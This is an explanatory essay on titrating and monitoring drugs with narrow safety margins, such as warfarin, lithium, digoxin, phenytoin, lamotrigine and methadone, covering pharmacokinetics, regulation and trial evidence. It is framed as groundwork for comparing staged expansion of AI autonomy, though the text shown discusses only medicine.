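# Dose titration and blood-level monitoring for drugs with a narrow safety margin, and whether AI systems can be given more capability or autonomy in the same way

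## Drugs whose helpful and harmful doses lie close together

Warfarin prevents blood clots, lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder, and digoxin strengthens a failing heart and slows a racing one. Each is a narrow-margin drug, meaning that it helps at one dose and does serious harm at a dose not much higher. Too little warfarin leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause a fatal bleed. Patients also differ widely in the dose they need, so a doctor can rarely work out the right one beforehand. Doctors start with a low dose, check the drug's effect or its level in the blood, and adjust. Titration means changing a dose in steps according to the response to the previous step. Therapeutic drug monitoring means measuring the drug's level in the blood in order to adjust the dose.

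AI developers also tend to expand in stages what their systems can do and what the systems may do without a person's approval. Whether the medical procedure could guide them depends on why it works for drugs, and it does not work for every drug or every kind of harm.

### The dose-response curve and the therapeutic index

A dose-response curve plots the effect of a drug, or the share of people who respond to it, against the dose or the blood level. The curve is usually S-shaped, with little response at low doses, a rise through the middle range, and then a plateau. A drug has one such curve for benefit and at least one for harm, which lies further to the right. Hitchings explains in *Monitoring drug therapy* that once the benefit curve flattens, each increase in dose adds less benefit, while the risk of toxicity may rise markedly.

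The therapeutic index expresses the gap between the benefit and harm curves as one number, the dose that harms half of people divided by the dose that helps half of them. An index of 3 does not guarantee a threefold safety margin, because it compares only the midpoints of the curves. Doctors also need to avoid doses that harm a small share of patients, so the lower tail of the harm curve matters more in practice, and two drugs with the same index can have very different tails.

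A standard formula makes this concrete. Let C be the blood level, and let the share of patients who respond be

C^n / (C^n + C50^n)

where C50 is the level at which half respond and n sets the steepness of the curve. Put C50 at 1 for benefit and at 3 for toxicity, so that the index is 3 whatever the value of n. The table compares a steep pair of curves (n = 4) with a shallow pair (n = 2).

| Blood level C | Benefit, steep | Toxicity, steep | Benefit, shallow | Toxicity, shallow |
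|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 67% | 2% | 59% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 84% | 6% | 69% | 20% |
| 1.8 | 91% | 11% | 76% | 26% |

At a level of 1.5, the steep drug is a reasonable treatment for a serious disease. The shallow drug poisons a fifth of patients at that level and helps fewer than the steep drug does. If a doctor accepts toxicity in at most 5% of patients, the steep drug helps 81% of patients and the shallow drug helps 32%. At every level, the odds of benefit divided by the odds of toxicity equal the index raised to the power n. This ratio is 81 for the steep drug and 9 for the shallow one, so the shallow drug would need an index of 9 to do as well.

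The drug with the steep curve is better at the right dose, but drifting away from that dose does more harm. If the level rises by a fifth, from 1.5 to 1.8, toxicity nearly doubles on the steep curve and grows by about a third on the shallow one.

The dose-response curve for a whole population can be shallow because patients have different thresholds, even if each patient's own threshold is fairly sharp. Any single dose is then a poor compromise, but a dose fitted to each patient might work for nearly everyone, provided that each person's threshold for harm is above their threshold for benefit. Titration is most useful in this situation.

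Doctors titrate a dose towards the therapeutic range, which is the span of blood levels, or of a measured effect, within which most patients benefit without serious harm. The limits of this range are less exact than they look on a laboratory report. According to NPS, an Australian organisation that advises prescribers, most ranges come from observing small groups of patients, and benefit does not begin abruptly at the lower limit, nor toxicity at the upper one. Some people do well below the range, and others fall ill within it.

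### How the US regulator defines a narrow margin

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies a drug as having a "narrow therapeutic index" if small differences in dose or blood level may lead to serious treatment failure, or to reactions that are life-threatening or cause lasting or significant disability. For example, treatment fails when a transplant patient loses the organ because they had too little of an immune-suppressing drug. The definition does not include a numerical index. Its current wording is in FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), a guidance document for companies seeking approval of generic drugs.

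*Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises an older federal regulation under which the margin is narrow if the dose that kills half of subjects is less than twice the dose that helps half, or if the lowest toxic blood level is less than twice the lowest effective one. According to an archived FDA letter, the regulation also includes the condition that safe and effective use requires careful titration and monitoring.

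In practice, the FDA classifies some drugs as narrow even though their ratio of toxic to effective levels is above two. In *Understanding Generic Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, a 2022 webinar, the FDA scientist Jiang estimated the ratio at 2.7 for phenytoin and 2.5 for carbamazepine, two epilepsy drugs that the agency counts as narrow. Lamotrigine, another epilepsy drug, has a ratio of about 10 and is not counted as narrow. The classification also depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong level are, whether doctors monitor the drug, and whether they adjust the dose in small amounts, typically by less than 20%.

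Another trait on Jiang's list is that the blood level of a narrow-margin drug varies little within the same person on the same dose, by no more than about 30%, and by about 11% for phenytoin. Adjusting doses by blood test could hardly work otherwise. If a patient's level swung widely from week to week on an unchanged dose, a test on Tuesday would be a poor guide to the level on Friday, and the doctor would be changing the dose in response to random variation.

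The narrow safety margin is also why the FDA is stricter about generic copies of these drugs. A patient's dose is set using a particular product, so switching to a copy that the body absorbs differently changes the effective dose without anyone prescribing the change. To test an ordinary copy, volunteers take it and the original on separate occasions, and the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of average exposures must lie between 80% and 125%. For narrow-margin drugs, the FDA recommends that each volunteer take each product twice, so that the test also measures how much the drug's level varies within one person.

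The copy must then meet both the ordinary limits and a second set scaled to the original's own variability. Jiang puts these at about 90% to 111% when the original varies by 10% within a person, and about 95% to 105% when it varies by 5%. The copy must also not vary much more than the original. The amount of drug in the tablet must be within 5% of the labelled amount, compared with 10% for other drugs.

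Other regulators use different rules. According to Liu and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency sets fixed limits of 90.00% to 111.11% for total exposure, while Japan generally keeps the ordinary limits and adds conditions. In *Navigating the Draft ICH M13B Additional Strengths Biowaiver Guideline*, Zhang, Tampal and Raines (2025) expected a draft international standard to be released for consultation in June 2027.

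Tight limits do not fully solve the problem. Two generics can each pass against the original while sitting at opposite ends of the permitted range, so switching between them can be a larger change than either test showed. Liu and colleagues also describe a generic version of tacrolimus, a drug against transplant rejection, that may have produced higher peak blood levels than the original. The FDA withdrew its rating as interchangeable after it had gone on sale. Evidence on outcomes is more reassuring. Jiang cites a study of 33,645 older patients starting warfarin, in which stroke, major bleeding and death were no more common with generics than with the brand. However, the study was observational and did not address switching during treatment, which is the harder case.

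### The loop

Stripped to its parts, the procedure has five steps.

1. Dose. The doctor chooses a dose, usually a low one.
2. Wait. The drug accumulates until it leaves the body as fast as the patient takes it in (steady state), and a measurement before then can mislead.
3. Measure. The doctor checks an effect or a blood level. Levels rise and fall between doses, so the timing has to be consistent, and the usual choice is the trough level, just before the next dose.
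4. Compare. The doctor sets the result against the target, with an eye to the patient as well as the number.
5. Adjust. The doctor raises, lowers or keeps the dose, and after any change goes back to waiting.

The second step goes wrong when doctors are impatient. Hitchings describes a "ping-pong" pattern in which a doctor makes a large dose change, measures the level again too early, reacts to partly random fluctuation, and so causes the instability that monitoring was meant to control. The advice is to make small changes and measure again only when the level has reached its new steady state. Drugs that stay in the body for a long time are an exception, because an early measurement can show that the level is on course to overshoot while there is still time to cut the dose.

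What a doctor should measure depends on what they can observe in time to adjust the dose. Hitchings ranks the options by how closely they track what the patient cares about, with the outcome itself ranked highest. For example, a doctor sedating a patient for a procedure can watch the patient and stop giving the drug once they are drowsy enough, which works at least as well as any blood test.

Doctors cannot choose the dose of a preventive drug by waiting for the outcome it is meant to prevent. Warfarin is given to prevent strokes, and a stroke comes too late to guide the dose. The doctor needs a surrogate, a measurement that does not itself matter to the patient but predicts the outcome that does. A good surrogate for warfarin is the INR (international normalised ratio), a standardised measure of how slowly blood clots.

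Lithium has no such surrogate. It prevents episodes of mania and depression that might not have come for months, and no laboratory test shows whether it is working. Doctors therefore rely on the level of the drug in the blood, which Hitchings calls the monitoring parameter of "last resort". Blood levels are worth measuring when a drug's effect is hard to observe, its safety margin is narrow and the level predicts the effect reasonably well. Digoxin falls between these cases. Doctors judge its benefit mainly from the heart rate or the patient's condition, and measure the blood level when they suspect poisoning or missed doses.

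A blood level ranks last because many things can change how it relates to the drug's effect. About nine tenths of the phenytoin in blood, for example, is bound to proteins and only the free tenth acts, but the common test counts both. NPS notes that in kidney disease the free share can double. A patient whose free share has doubled has as much active drug at a total level of 15 mg/L as another patient would have at 30. A doctor relying on the total would see no reason to cut the dose, because 15 is in the middle of the usual range of 10 to 20.

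Even so, a mediocre measurement can be much better than none. NPS credits blood tests with rescuing theophylline, an asthma drug, in the 1970s, because doctors could then largely avoid the serious poisonings of earlier years. This judgement is based on practice rather than a trial.

### Dosing without a known mechanism

None of the five steps requires knowing how the drug works, and for long periods nobody did. Written references to foxglove as a remedy go back to 1250, according to *Digoxin Revisited* (Saad, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026). William Withering, an English physician and botanist, made it manageable and published his results in 1785, after about ten years of using the plant. He wrote in *An Account of the Foxglove and some of its Medical Uses* that "Experience and cautious attention gradually taught me how to use it."

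The rules that came out of those years are recognisably a titration scheme. An adult was to take one to three grains (about 65 to 195 milligrams) of the powdered leaf twice a day. The doctor was to continue until the patient passed more urine, which was the purpose, or felt sick, developed a slow pulse or had diarrhoea, and to stop at the first of these signs.

Withering had also learned that dosing patients until they became sick was unnecessary and could even reduce their flow of urine. The sickness sometimes began many hours after the last dose, so a doctor who waited for it before stopping had already given too much. Withering reported every case, including failures and badly treated cases, because he thought selected successes would prove nothing.

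All this rested on Withering's mistaken view of foxglove as chiefly a diuretic for dropsy, the swelling that doctors now trace in many patients to a failing heart. Researchers found the drug's actual target about 170 years later. In 1953 the Swiss physiologist Hans Jürg Schatzmann showed that compounds of this family stop red blood cells from pumping sodium and potassium across their membranes, and in 1957 the Danish biochemist Jens Christian Skou identified the enzyme that does the pumping.

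According to Saad and colleagues, partly blocking the pump makes sodium build up inside the heart muscle cell. This slows a second transporter, which uses the sodium gradient to expel calcium, and the extra calcium makes the muscle contract harder. But this may not be why patients benefit. Some researchers attribute much of the benefit to the drug's calming effect on the nerves and hormones that overstimulate a failing heart.

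Warfarin has a similar but shorter history. Doctors began prescribing it in the 1950s. In the 1970s, biochemists worked out that it blocks the recycling of vitamin K, which the liver needs to make clotting factors, but researchers didn't identify the gene for the enzyme it blocks until 2004. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported lithium's effect on mania in 1949, but there is still no generally accepted explanation of how it helps patients. The main proposals are that it interferes with the recycling of inositol, a molecule that cells use in signalling, or that it inhibits an enzyme called GSK-3.

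Doctors can titrate a drug without knowing how it works, but only if several fairly demanding conditions hold. Some sign must change with the dose and appear before serious harm does, as nausea often does with foxglove. The delay between a dose and its full effect must be short enough to wait out, and known well enough that the doctor does wait. The patient's response to a given dose must stay much the same from month to month. Lowering the dose must reverse most of the effect, because otherwise a high measurement comes too late to help. Doctors must also have treated enough earlier patients, and recorded the failures honestly, to establish a target.

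Knowing a drug's mechanism can warn us about conditions that nobody has tried yet, which these regularities cannot do. Potassium and digoxin compete at the same pump, so a pharmacologist can predict that a patient who loses potassium will become more sensitive to an unchanged dose. Withering could have learned this only from patients who came to harm. Even following the stopping rule carefully would not protect every patient, because in some the first sign of too much foxglove is a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm.

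## Choosing the first dose, the size of each step and the wait between steps

Withering's patients sometimes became sick many hours after their last dose of foxglove. Arithmetic can explain much of the delay between taking a drug and feeling its full effect. It also helps a doctor decide how much to give first, how far to raise the dose and how long to wait before judging the result.

### The level that a dose leads to

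The body removes most drugs in proportion to the amount present, so the more drug there is in the blood, the more leaves each hour. Clearance is the volume of blood that the body empties of drug in an hour. Over one dosing interval, the body removes an amount equal to the clearance times the average level times the length of the interval. Over the same interval the patient takes in one dose, or whatever fraction of it gets through the gut and liver into the bloodstream. At steady state the two amounts are equal, which gives

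average level = (absorbed fraction × dose) ÷ (clearance × dosing interval)

Birkett (1996), in *Pharmacokinetics made easy 11 designing dose regimens*, uses the asthma drug theophylline as an example. If a patient with a clearance of 2.6 litres an hour receives 300 mg into a vein every 8 hours, the blood level settles at 300 ÷ (2.6 × 8), or 14.4 mg/L, which is within the usual range of 10 to 20 mg/L. The whole dose reaches the bloodstream because it is given into a vein. Only about 20% of a morphine dose taken by mouth does, so the oral dose has to be about five times the injected one.

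The drug level takes about five half-lives to come close to steady state. In a patient who has been at steady state for months, the total amount of drug stays the same. The drug from doses up to last night halves with every half-life, so the drug from later doses must make up the difference, supplying 50% of the total after one half-life, 75% after two, 87.5% after three, 94% after four and 97% after five. A patient who starts treatment today has only the drug from new doses, so their level rises through the same percentages. This reasoning works because each dose behaves as if the others were not there, a property that Yousef, Yáñez and colleagues (2024), in *Upholding or Breaking the Law of Superposition in Pharmacokinetics*, treat as the foundation of dosing calculations.

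Doubling the dose doubles the plateau, but the blood level takes just as long to reach it. Every change of dose restarts the wait, because the level has to move from the old plateau to the new one. The usual rule is to wait four to five half-lives, though Therapeutics Initiative (2023), a drug-information group at the University of British Columbia, points out that the level is already close to the plateau after three or four.

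### Raising the dose faster than the drug accumulates

An imaginary drug has a half-life of 36 hours, so 63% of any dose is still in the body after 24 hours. A patient takes it once a day. It works when the body holds between 75 and 120 mg just after the daily dose, and is dangerous above 120 mg. The doctor starts at 30 mg, sees no improvement, and adds 10 mg to the dose each day until the amount in the body is in range.

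| Day | Daily dose | Amount in the body | Amount if the dose had stayed at 30 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 mg | 30 mg | 30 mg |
| 2 | 40 mg | 59 mg | 49 mg |
| 3 | 50 mg | 87 mg | 61 mg |
| 4 | 50 mg | 105 mg | 68 mg |
| 5 | 50 mg | 116 mg | 73 mg |
| 6 | 50 mg | 123 mg | 76 mg |
| 8 | 50 mg | 130 mg | 79 mg |
| Plateau | 50 mg | 135 mg | 81 mg |

On day 3 the patient is in range and the doctor stops raising the dose. Three days later, on the same dose, the amount of drug in the body crosses the danger line and keeps rising. If the doctor had kept the patient on the first dose, the amount would have come into range on day 6 and settled at 81 mg.

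A blood test on day 3 would only have reinforced the mistake, because it measures how much drug is in the body now, while the doctor needs to know how much there will be once the drug has finished accumulating at the present dose. A doctor who knows the half-life can estimate that eventual level from the reading. If the patient has taken the same dose for exactly one half-life, for example, the eventual level is about twice the reading.

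But the doctor rarely knows the patient's own half-life. Published values are usually averages from small groups, and Therapeutics Initiative warns that steady state "seldom applies in sick people", whose kidneys or liver may be getting worse during treatment. *Pharmacokinetics in children with chronic kidney disease* gives the half-life as 0.693 times the volume of distribution divided by the clearance. The volume of distribution is the volume the drug would fill if it were everywhere as concentrated as it is in the blood. If kidney disease halves a patient's clearance, both the plateau and the time to reach it double.

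Early blood samples hardly distinguish a patient with half the normal clearance from a healthy person. When the healthy person's level has reached half of its plateau, the patient's level is only about 17% higher, although it will end up 100% higher. Therapeutics Initiative describes a 73-year-old with very poor kidney function who took gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain, at 300 mg three times a day. By day 10 the patient felt too sick to come to the appointment and went into hospital.

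### Loading doses

Sometimes a patient cannot wait for several half-lives. The doctor can then give a loading dose, a large first dose that fills the body to the target at once:

loading dose = target level × volume of distribution

Clearance does not appear in this formula because it determines only the maintenance dose, which is the amount of drug the patient needs afterwards to stay at the target. In Birkett's theophylline example, the volume is 30 litres and the half-life is 8 hours. A loading dose of 600 mg, followed by 300 mg every 8 hours, puts the patient at steady state immediately. If the loading dose is somewhat too large or too small, the level still moves to the plateau set by the maintenance dose over the usual three to five half-lives.

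With a loading dose, the doctor can't first see how the patient reacts to a lower level. Phenobarbitone, an old epilepsy drug with a half-life of about four days, takes 12 to 20 days to reach steady state. The formula gives a loading dose of 30 mg/L × 50 L, or 1.5 g, which Birkett notes would kill someone who is not used to the drug. Patients can tolerate the same level if they reach it gradually, because their bodies adapt.

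A common compromise is to split the loading dose, which in effect lets the doctor titrate within minutes or hours. Doctors often give digoxin in three parts, eight hours apart, because each part takes about six hours to have its full effect. They can then stop before the last part if the patient shows signs of poisoning. Lignocaine, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, can poison the brain if a large dose goes in faster than it can spread out of the blood. One regimen starts with 1 mg per kilogram, followed by up to three doses of half that size, 8 to 10 minutes apart.

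An early blood sample does make sense after a loading dose, because it shows how much of the drug is in the body at that point. *Preventing phenytoin intoxication*, a 2004 article in a family-practice journal, recommends taking the sample half an hour to an hour after intravenous phenytoin, or 16 to 24 hours after an accelerated load by mouth. According to the article, a high reading means that the patient starts maintenance treatment already close to poisoning, and a low one means a greater risk of seizures. The sample doesn't show whether the daily dose that follows is right.

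### Equal steps with unequal effects

Everything so far assumes that doubling the dose doubles the level. With phenytoin it does not, because the liver enzymes that break the drug down are close to full capacity at ordinary doses. The amount that they remove in a day is

Vmax × level ÷ (Km + level)

where Vmax is the most they can remove and Km is the level at which they work at half that rate. At steady state this amount equals the daily dose, R, and rearranging gives

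level = Km × R ÷ (Vmax − R)

*Nonlinear Pharmacokinetic Models* (2001), a set of lecture slides, puts the average Vmax at 500 mg a day and the average Km at about 4 mg/L. With those values, a daily dose of 300 mg leads to a level of 6 mg/L, 400 mg to 16 mg/L, and 450 mg to 36 mg/L. The increase from 300 to 400 mg brings the level into the usual range of 10 to 20 mg/L, but another 50 mg takes it far above that range. At 500 mg a day, the level keeps rising for as long as the patient takes the drug.

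For small changes, a 1% increase in dose raises the level by Vmax ÷ (Vmax − R) per cent. That is 2.5% at a daily dose of 300 mg, 5% at 400 mg and 10% at 450 mg. The FDA allows tablets to contain up to 5% more drug than the label states, and at 400 mg a day that excess would raise the average patient's level from 16 to 21 mg/L. A similar sensitivity explains a wave of phenytoin poisonings in Australia after a manufacturer changed the filler in its capsules.

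Few patients match the average, and the slides give ranges of 100 to 1,000 mg a day for Vmax and 1 to 15 mg/L for Km. *What is meant by non-linear pharmacokinetics?* (Birkett, 1994) describes a patient with a Vmax of 450 mg a day and a Km of 5 mg/L, both unremarkable values. This patient reaches 10 mg/L on 300 mg a day, 20 mg/L on 360 mg and 40 mg/L on 400 mg. The dose that suits the average patient would poison this one, and the doctor cannot tell them apart before treatment starts.

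One remedy is to take smaller steps as the level rises. *Preventing phenytoin intoxication* recommends raising the daily dose by 100 mg if the level is below 7 mg/L, by 50 mg if it is between 7 and 11, and by 30 mg at 12. For both of the patients above, these steps raise the level to at most about 20 mg/L. The guide applies only to levels at steady state.

The doctor can also use the earlier steps to work out the patient's own curve, because two doses and the steady levels they produced are enough to solve for Vmax and Km. In an example from *Nonlinear Pharmacokinetic Models*, 300 mg a day gives 8 mg/L and 350 mg a day gives 20 mg/L, so Vmax is 394 mg a day and Km is 2.5 mg/L. A target of 15 mg/L then calls for about 338 mg a day. The calculation works only if the patient took every tablet and both levels had settled, which takes longer at higher levels.

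Birkett puts phenytoin's half-life at about 12 hours at low levels and a week or more at high ones, so near the top of the range steady state can take one to three weeks. High levels also fall slowly after the last dose. A patient at 25 mg/L may fall only to 23 in a day, whereas a constant half-life of 12 hours would bring them to about 6. According to the University of Aberdeen's *What are the Main Concentration-time Relationships?*, the first sign that the enzymes have reached capacity is usually an adverse effect, unless somebody is measuring the level.

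### Lamotrigine and the risk of a severe rash

Some schedules are slow for reasons other than accumulation. Lamotrigine, which the FDA does not count as a narrow-margin drug, has a half-life of roughly a day when taken alone, so its blood level settles in about a week. Doctors still take more than a month to reach a full dose because the drug can cause a rash. Most of these rashes are harmless, but a few turn into Stevens-Johnson syndrome or toxic epidermal necrolysis, which make the skin blister and peel off and can be fatal.

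The first dose appears to matter a great deal. *A Case of Toxic Epidermal Necrolysis Caused by Lamotrigine* cites a study of 3,071 patients by Werz. A rash developed in 1% of those who started lamotrigine on 25 mg, 9% on 50 mg, 12% on 100 mg and 38% on 200 mg. These figures include rashes of any severity, and people who started on high doses may have differed in other ways, such as which other drugs they took.

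The evidence on severe rashes is weaker. *Rash in Adult and Pediatric Patients Treated with Lamotrigine* reports that 0.3% of adults and 1.0% of children had a rash associated with hospital admission in the early clinical trials, many of which used faster schedules than today's. *Trigeminal neuralgia*, a practical guide to a severe facial pain, puts the rate of severe rash at 0.01% to 0.1% since doctors adopted slow titration. At five British epilepsy centres, 12 of 805 patients had serious rashes before the manufacturer lowered the recommended first dose, compared with none of the other 245 afterwards. At the earlier rate, fewer than four cases would have been expected among those 245, so chance could account for much of the difference.

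The official wording has been inconsistent too. The boxed warning in the FDA's *LAMICTAL (lamotrigine) tablets* lists a high first dose, fast escalation and treatment with valproate, another epilepsy drug, as factors that may increase the risk of serious rash. The dosing instructions reproduced in NDCList's *Lamictal Tablet, For Suspension* describe the same three links as "suggestions, yet to be proven". Proving them would take a very large trial. If one patient in a thousand has a serious rash, a trial would need about 47,000 people in each group to reliably detect a halving of that risk.

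I think the case for caution is still good, mainly because the doctor cannot count on undoing the harm.

Guideline Central's *lamotrigine (LAMICTAL XR) Drug Information* includes a boxed warning that stopping the slow-release drug may not prevent a rash from becoming life-threatening or disfiguring. A doctor who starts with a high dose and watches for a rash may therefore see it too late.

The delay can also be long. *Lamotrigine-associated SJS/TEN overlap during valproate co-therapy*, a 2026 case report, describes a patient already taking valproate, which slows the removal of lamotrigine. The recommended schedule for such patients is 25 mg every other day for two weeks, then 25 mg daily for two more. This patient started on 50 mg daily, four times the recommended amount, and the severe reaction began 31 days later.

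Doctors do not know whether patients are protected by the low starting dose, the slow increase, or both. *A new rapid titration protocol for lamotrigine* describes an attempt to separate the two effects, in which 33 adults with epilepsy started on a very low dose and reached 200 mg a day within 11 days. A group of that size can provide some evidence about common rashes, but almost none about a reaction that affects one patient in a thousand.

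### Deaths in the first weeks of methadone

Accumulation alone can kill a patient taking methadone, a long-acting opioid that doctors prescribe to people dependent on heroin or similar drugs. An overdose stops the patient's breathing. *Prognostic Factors in Acute Methadone Toxicity* gives a half-life of 15 to 52 hours, so the imaginary 36-hour drug in the table is a fair model of how methadone builds up.

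As little as 20 mg of methadone can kill a person with no tolerance to opioids, according to *The Role of Risk or Contributory Death Factors in Methadone-Related Fatalities*, a review of published cases. The review found that deaths occurred mostly in the first week of treatment or among people who were not in treatment at all. The early days are dangerous partly because a patient who still has withdrawal symptoms on day 2 or 3 may ask for a higher dose, or take heroin as well, while the methadone already prescribed is still accumulating in the body.

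*Retention of patients in opioid substitution treatment*, a systematic review, describes a high risk of death in the first four weeks of treatment and in the first four weeks after it ends. But *From restrictive to more liberal*, a study of Norway's national programme over 12 years, found no rise in overdose deaths in the first weeks of treatment. The way a programme starts its patients may therefore matter as much as the drug.

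*Methadone induction in primary care (ANRS-Methaville)* describes a cautious protocol from a French trial of starting methadone in general practice. The first dose was at most 40 mg a day, and a doctor examined the patient two or four hours after it. The doctor could then add 10 mg every two to four days, with a visit 48 hours after each increase. By that visit, the blood level has completed 89% of its eventual rise in a patient with a 15-hour half-life, but only 47% in a patient with a 52-hour half-life. The protocol relies on small steps and repeated visits to make up for not waiting for steady state.

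Waiting longer is also risky, because people dependent on opioids are in danger without treatment. *Pharmacological and Behavioral Treatment of Opioid Use Disorder* cites a meta-analysis that found 11.3 deaths per 1,000 person-years in methadone treatment and 36.1 outside it. If treatment caused the whole difference, which is doubtful, each week outside treatment would lead to about one extra death per 2,000 people.

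The danger of the first weeks does not make methadone the worse choice overall. *Methadone vs Buprenorphine-Naloxone in Opioid Overdose Survivors* (2026) compared similar groups of patients in Ontario who had survived an overdose. Within a year, 5.6% of those who started methadone had died, compared with 7.1% of those who started buprenorphine-naloxone, which is harder to overdose on.

### Heart failure and the cost of low doses

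The best evidence that raising doses slowly does harm comes from heart failure. The STRONG-HF trial (Mebazaa, Davison and colleagues, 2022, *Safety, tolerability and efficacy of up-titration of guideline-directed medical therapies*) randomised 1,078 patients at 87 hospitals in 14 countries who were about to go home after an episode of acute heart failure. Half received their local doctors' usual care. The rest received three kinds of drug, each at 50% or more of the full dose, before leaving hospital, and were due to reach full doses two weeks later. The drugs were beta blockers, which slow the heart, and two kinds that counter hormones that raise blood pressure and make the body retain salt.

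The fast group had check-ups one, two, three and six weeks after randomisation, each with a physical examination and blood tests. Doctors were not to raise the beta blocker dose if the pulse was below 55 or the upper blood pressure reading was below 95. They were not to raise the other drugs if the upper blood pressure reading was below 95, potassium was above 5.0 mmol/L or kidney function was poor. They also measured NT-proBNP, a marker of strain on the heart. If it had risen by more than 10% since before discharge, they were to consider keeping the beta blocker dose unchanged.

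By day 90, 49% of the fast group were on a full dose of a beta blocker and 55% were on a full dose of a drug against the renin-angiotensin hormones, compared with 4% and 2% in usual care. Within 180 days, 15.2% of the fast group had died or gone back into hospital with heart failure, compared with 23.3% of the usual-care group, or one fewer such patient for every 12 treated. Adverse events were more common in the fast group (41% against 29%), chiefly low blood pressure, high potassium and kidney trouble, but serious ones were not (16% against 17%).

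The trial has weaknesses. Patients and doctors knew who was in which group. The safety board also stopped the trial early because the difference between the groups was so large, and stopping for that reason tends to exaggerate an effect. The difference in deaths alone was not statistically significant.

The trial also did not compare raising patients to the same dose quickly and slowly. Most of the usual-care group never reached full doses, so the result is better evidence of harm from staying on low doses than from taking a few extra weeks to reach full ones. More frequent visits probably do not explain the benefit, since Mebazaa and colleagues cite four earlier trials in which closer follow-up alone made no difference to deaths or readmissions.

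Most heart-failure drugs do not have a narrow safety margin, and Birkett lists beta blockers among the drugs with a wide one. Digoxin does have a narrow margin, but STRONG-HF did not raise its dose. Low blood pressure, a slow pulse and high potassium also show up in simple tests within days and usually improve when the doctor lowers the dose. The trial supports fast titration under those conditions but offers little guidance for a drug like phenytoin.

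### Full or low starting doses of levothyroxine

Levothyroxine is a closer match, because the FDA treats it as a narrow-margin drug. It replaces the hormone an underactive thyroid fails to produce. Doctors have traditionally started with a low dose in case a sudden rise in the hormone strained a heart with narrowed arteries. In 2005 Annemieke Roos and colleagues in Rotterdam published a randomised trial of what they called the "dogma" of starting low and going slow, according to MDedge's *Titrating Up May Not Be Needed for Hypothyroid*.

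The trial had 50 patients, with an average age of 47. None had known heart disease, and all passed stress tests for hidden disease. Half started on a full dose of 1.6 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, and half on 25 micrograms, which doctors raised by 25 micrograms every four weeks. Neither patients nor investigators knew who was taking which, because every dose came as the same volume of liquid.

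After 4 weeks, hormone levels were normal in 13 of the 25 patients on the full dose and in 1 of the 25 on the low dose. Average levels became normal at 4 weeks in the full-dose group and at 16 weeks in the low-dose group, but symptoms and quality of life improved at about the same rate in both. No patient in either group had heart symptoms.

This result gives neither side much support, because if no one out of 25 has a heart problem, the true risk could still be as high as 11%. In an editorial published with the trial, Leonard Wartofsky argued that many people with an underactive thyroid also have diabetes, often with undiagnosed heart disease, so having "no known" heart disease is not enough to justify a full dose. Wartofsky also objected that doctors would not use the slow schedule in practice. Wilke, in *You Take the High Road and I Take the Low Road*, doubted that reaching normal blood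 tests 12 weeks earlier helped patients if they could not feel the difference. BMJ Best Practice now advises a full starting dose for healthy adults aged 65 or younger.

A low starting dose can have greater drawbacks in ordinary practice than it did in the trial, because it works only if someone later raises the dose. *Patterns and persistence of use, effectiveness, safety, clinical inertia, and adherence* (2026) followed 398 patients, most of whom started on 25 or 50 micrograms. The median wait for the first check of thyroid function was 99 days, and 52% of patients missed their target. In a trial of older patients described in *Effect of Levothyroxine Therapy on the Development of Depressive Symptoms*, doctors checked thyroid function after six to eight weeks and adjusted the dose each time.

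### What should set the pace

The wait between steps should be long enough for the slowest process that leads from the dose to serious harm to run its course. For many drugs that process is accumulation, and four or five half-lives are enough, but for others that is only a minimum. Warfarin takes longer to show its effect than its blood level suggests, because clotting factors already in the blood need days to run down. With lamotrigine, the severe reaction can take weeks to appear, after the blood level has settled. In some disastrous first-in-human trials, investigators dosed the next volunteers before seeing how the first ones reacted.

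The size of a step should depend on how it would affect a sensitive patient once the drug has fully accumulated. That is why a reasonable increase in phenytoin shrinks from 100 mg to 30 mg as the blood level rises. The first dose has to be judged the same way, but at a time when the doctor knows least about the patient, which is the main argument for starting low. With each measured response, the doctor learns more about how sensitive the patient is and can choose the next step with more confidence.

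The doctor has to weigh all this against what the patient loses by waiting, which varies widely. In STRONG-HF, 8 more patients in every 100 died or returned to hospital within six months when doctors left doses low. In the levothyroxine trial, patients noticed no loss. Where waiting does serious harm, closer monitoring can justify raising the dose faster, provided that the drug's own harm shows up early in tests and fades when the dose comes down. More frequent checks cannot reveal an effect that has not happened yet. A doctor who examined a methadone patient every hour on the first day still could not see how much of the drug would build up by the fourth day on the same daily dose.

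## Warfarin: adjusting the dose to a measured effect

Doctors adjust the warfarin dose according to how long the patient's blood takes to clot, but this measurement can be misleading. Clotting time rises in the first days of treatment, before the patient is protected from clots, and for about two decades North American doctors relied on a version of the test that led them to prescribe too much.

### Why the test changes before the patient is protected

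Warfarin blocks VKOR, the enzyme that recycles vitamin K, so the liver has less of the vitamin it needs to activate four clotting proteins, factors II, VII, IX and X. The factors already in the blood run out at different speeds. *Pharmacology of anticoagulants used in the treatment of venous thromboembolism* (Nutescu, Burnett and colleagues, 2016) gives a half-life of 4 to 6 hours for factor VII and 42 to 72 hours for factor II. Warfarin also reduces the supply of protein C, which restrains clotting and has a half-life of about 8 hours.

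Suppose warfarin immediately cut the production of all these proteins to 30% of normal. The amount of each protein in the blood, as a share of normal, would then be 30% + 70% × 0.5^(time ÷ half-life).

| Time since production fell | Factor VII (half-life 5 h) | Protein C (8 h) | Factor X (40 h) | Factor II (60 h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 33% | 39% | 76% | 83% |
| 2 days | 30% | 31% | 60% | 70% |
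| 5 days | 30% | 30% | 39% | 48% |
| 7 days | 30% | 30% | 34% | 40% |

The clotting test is sensitive to factor VII, so the INR starts to rise within a day or two. But according to studies cited in *Anticoagulants beyond coagulation*, protection depends mainly on factors II and X, which have hardly begun to fall by then. Because protein C has already dropped, the patient's blood may even clot more easily than before treatment. These changes happen more slowly in practice than in the table, because warfarin has a half-life of about 40 hours and takes days to accumulate. According to Nutescu and colleagues, the full effect takes three to seven days or more to appear, both at the start of treatment and after every dose change.

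A patient who already has a dangerous clot therefore needs a second drug at first, usually heparin, which works at once. The US prescribing information, reproduced in RemedyRepack's *WARFARIN SODIUM tablets (crystalline), for oral use* (2026), recommends giving the two together for four to five days and until the INR shows the desired response. The minimum matters because the INR may reach its target too early.

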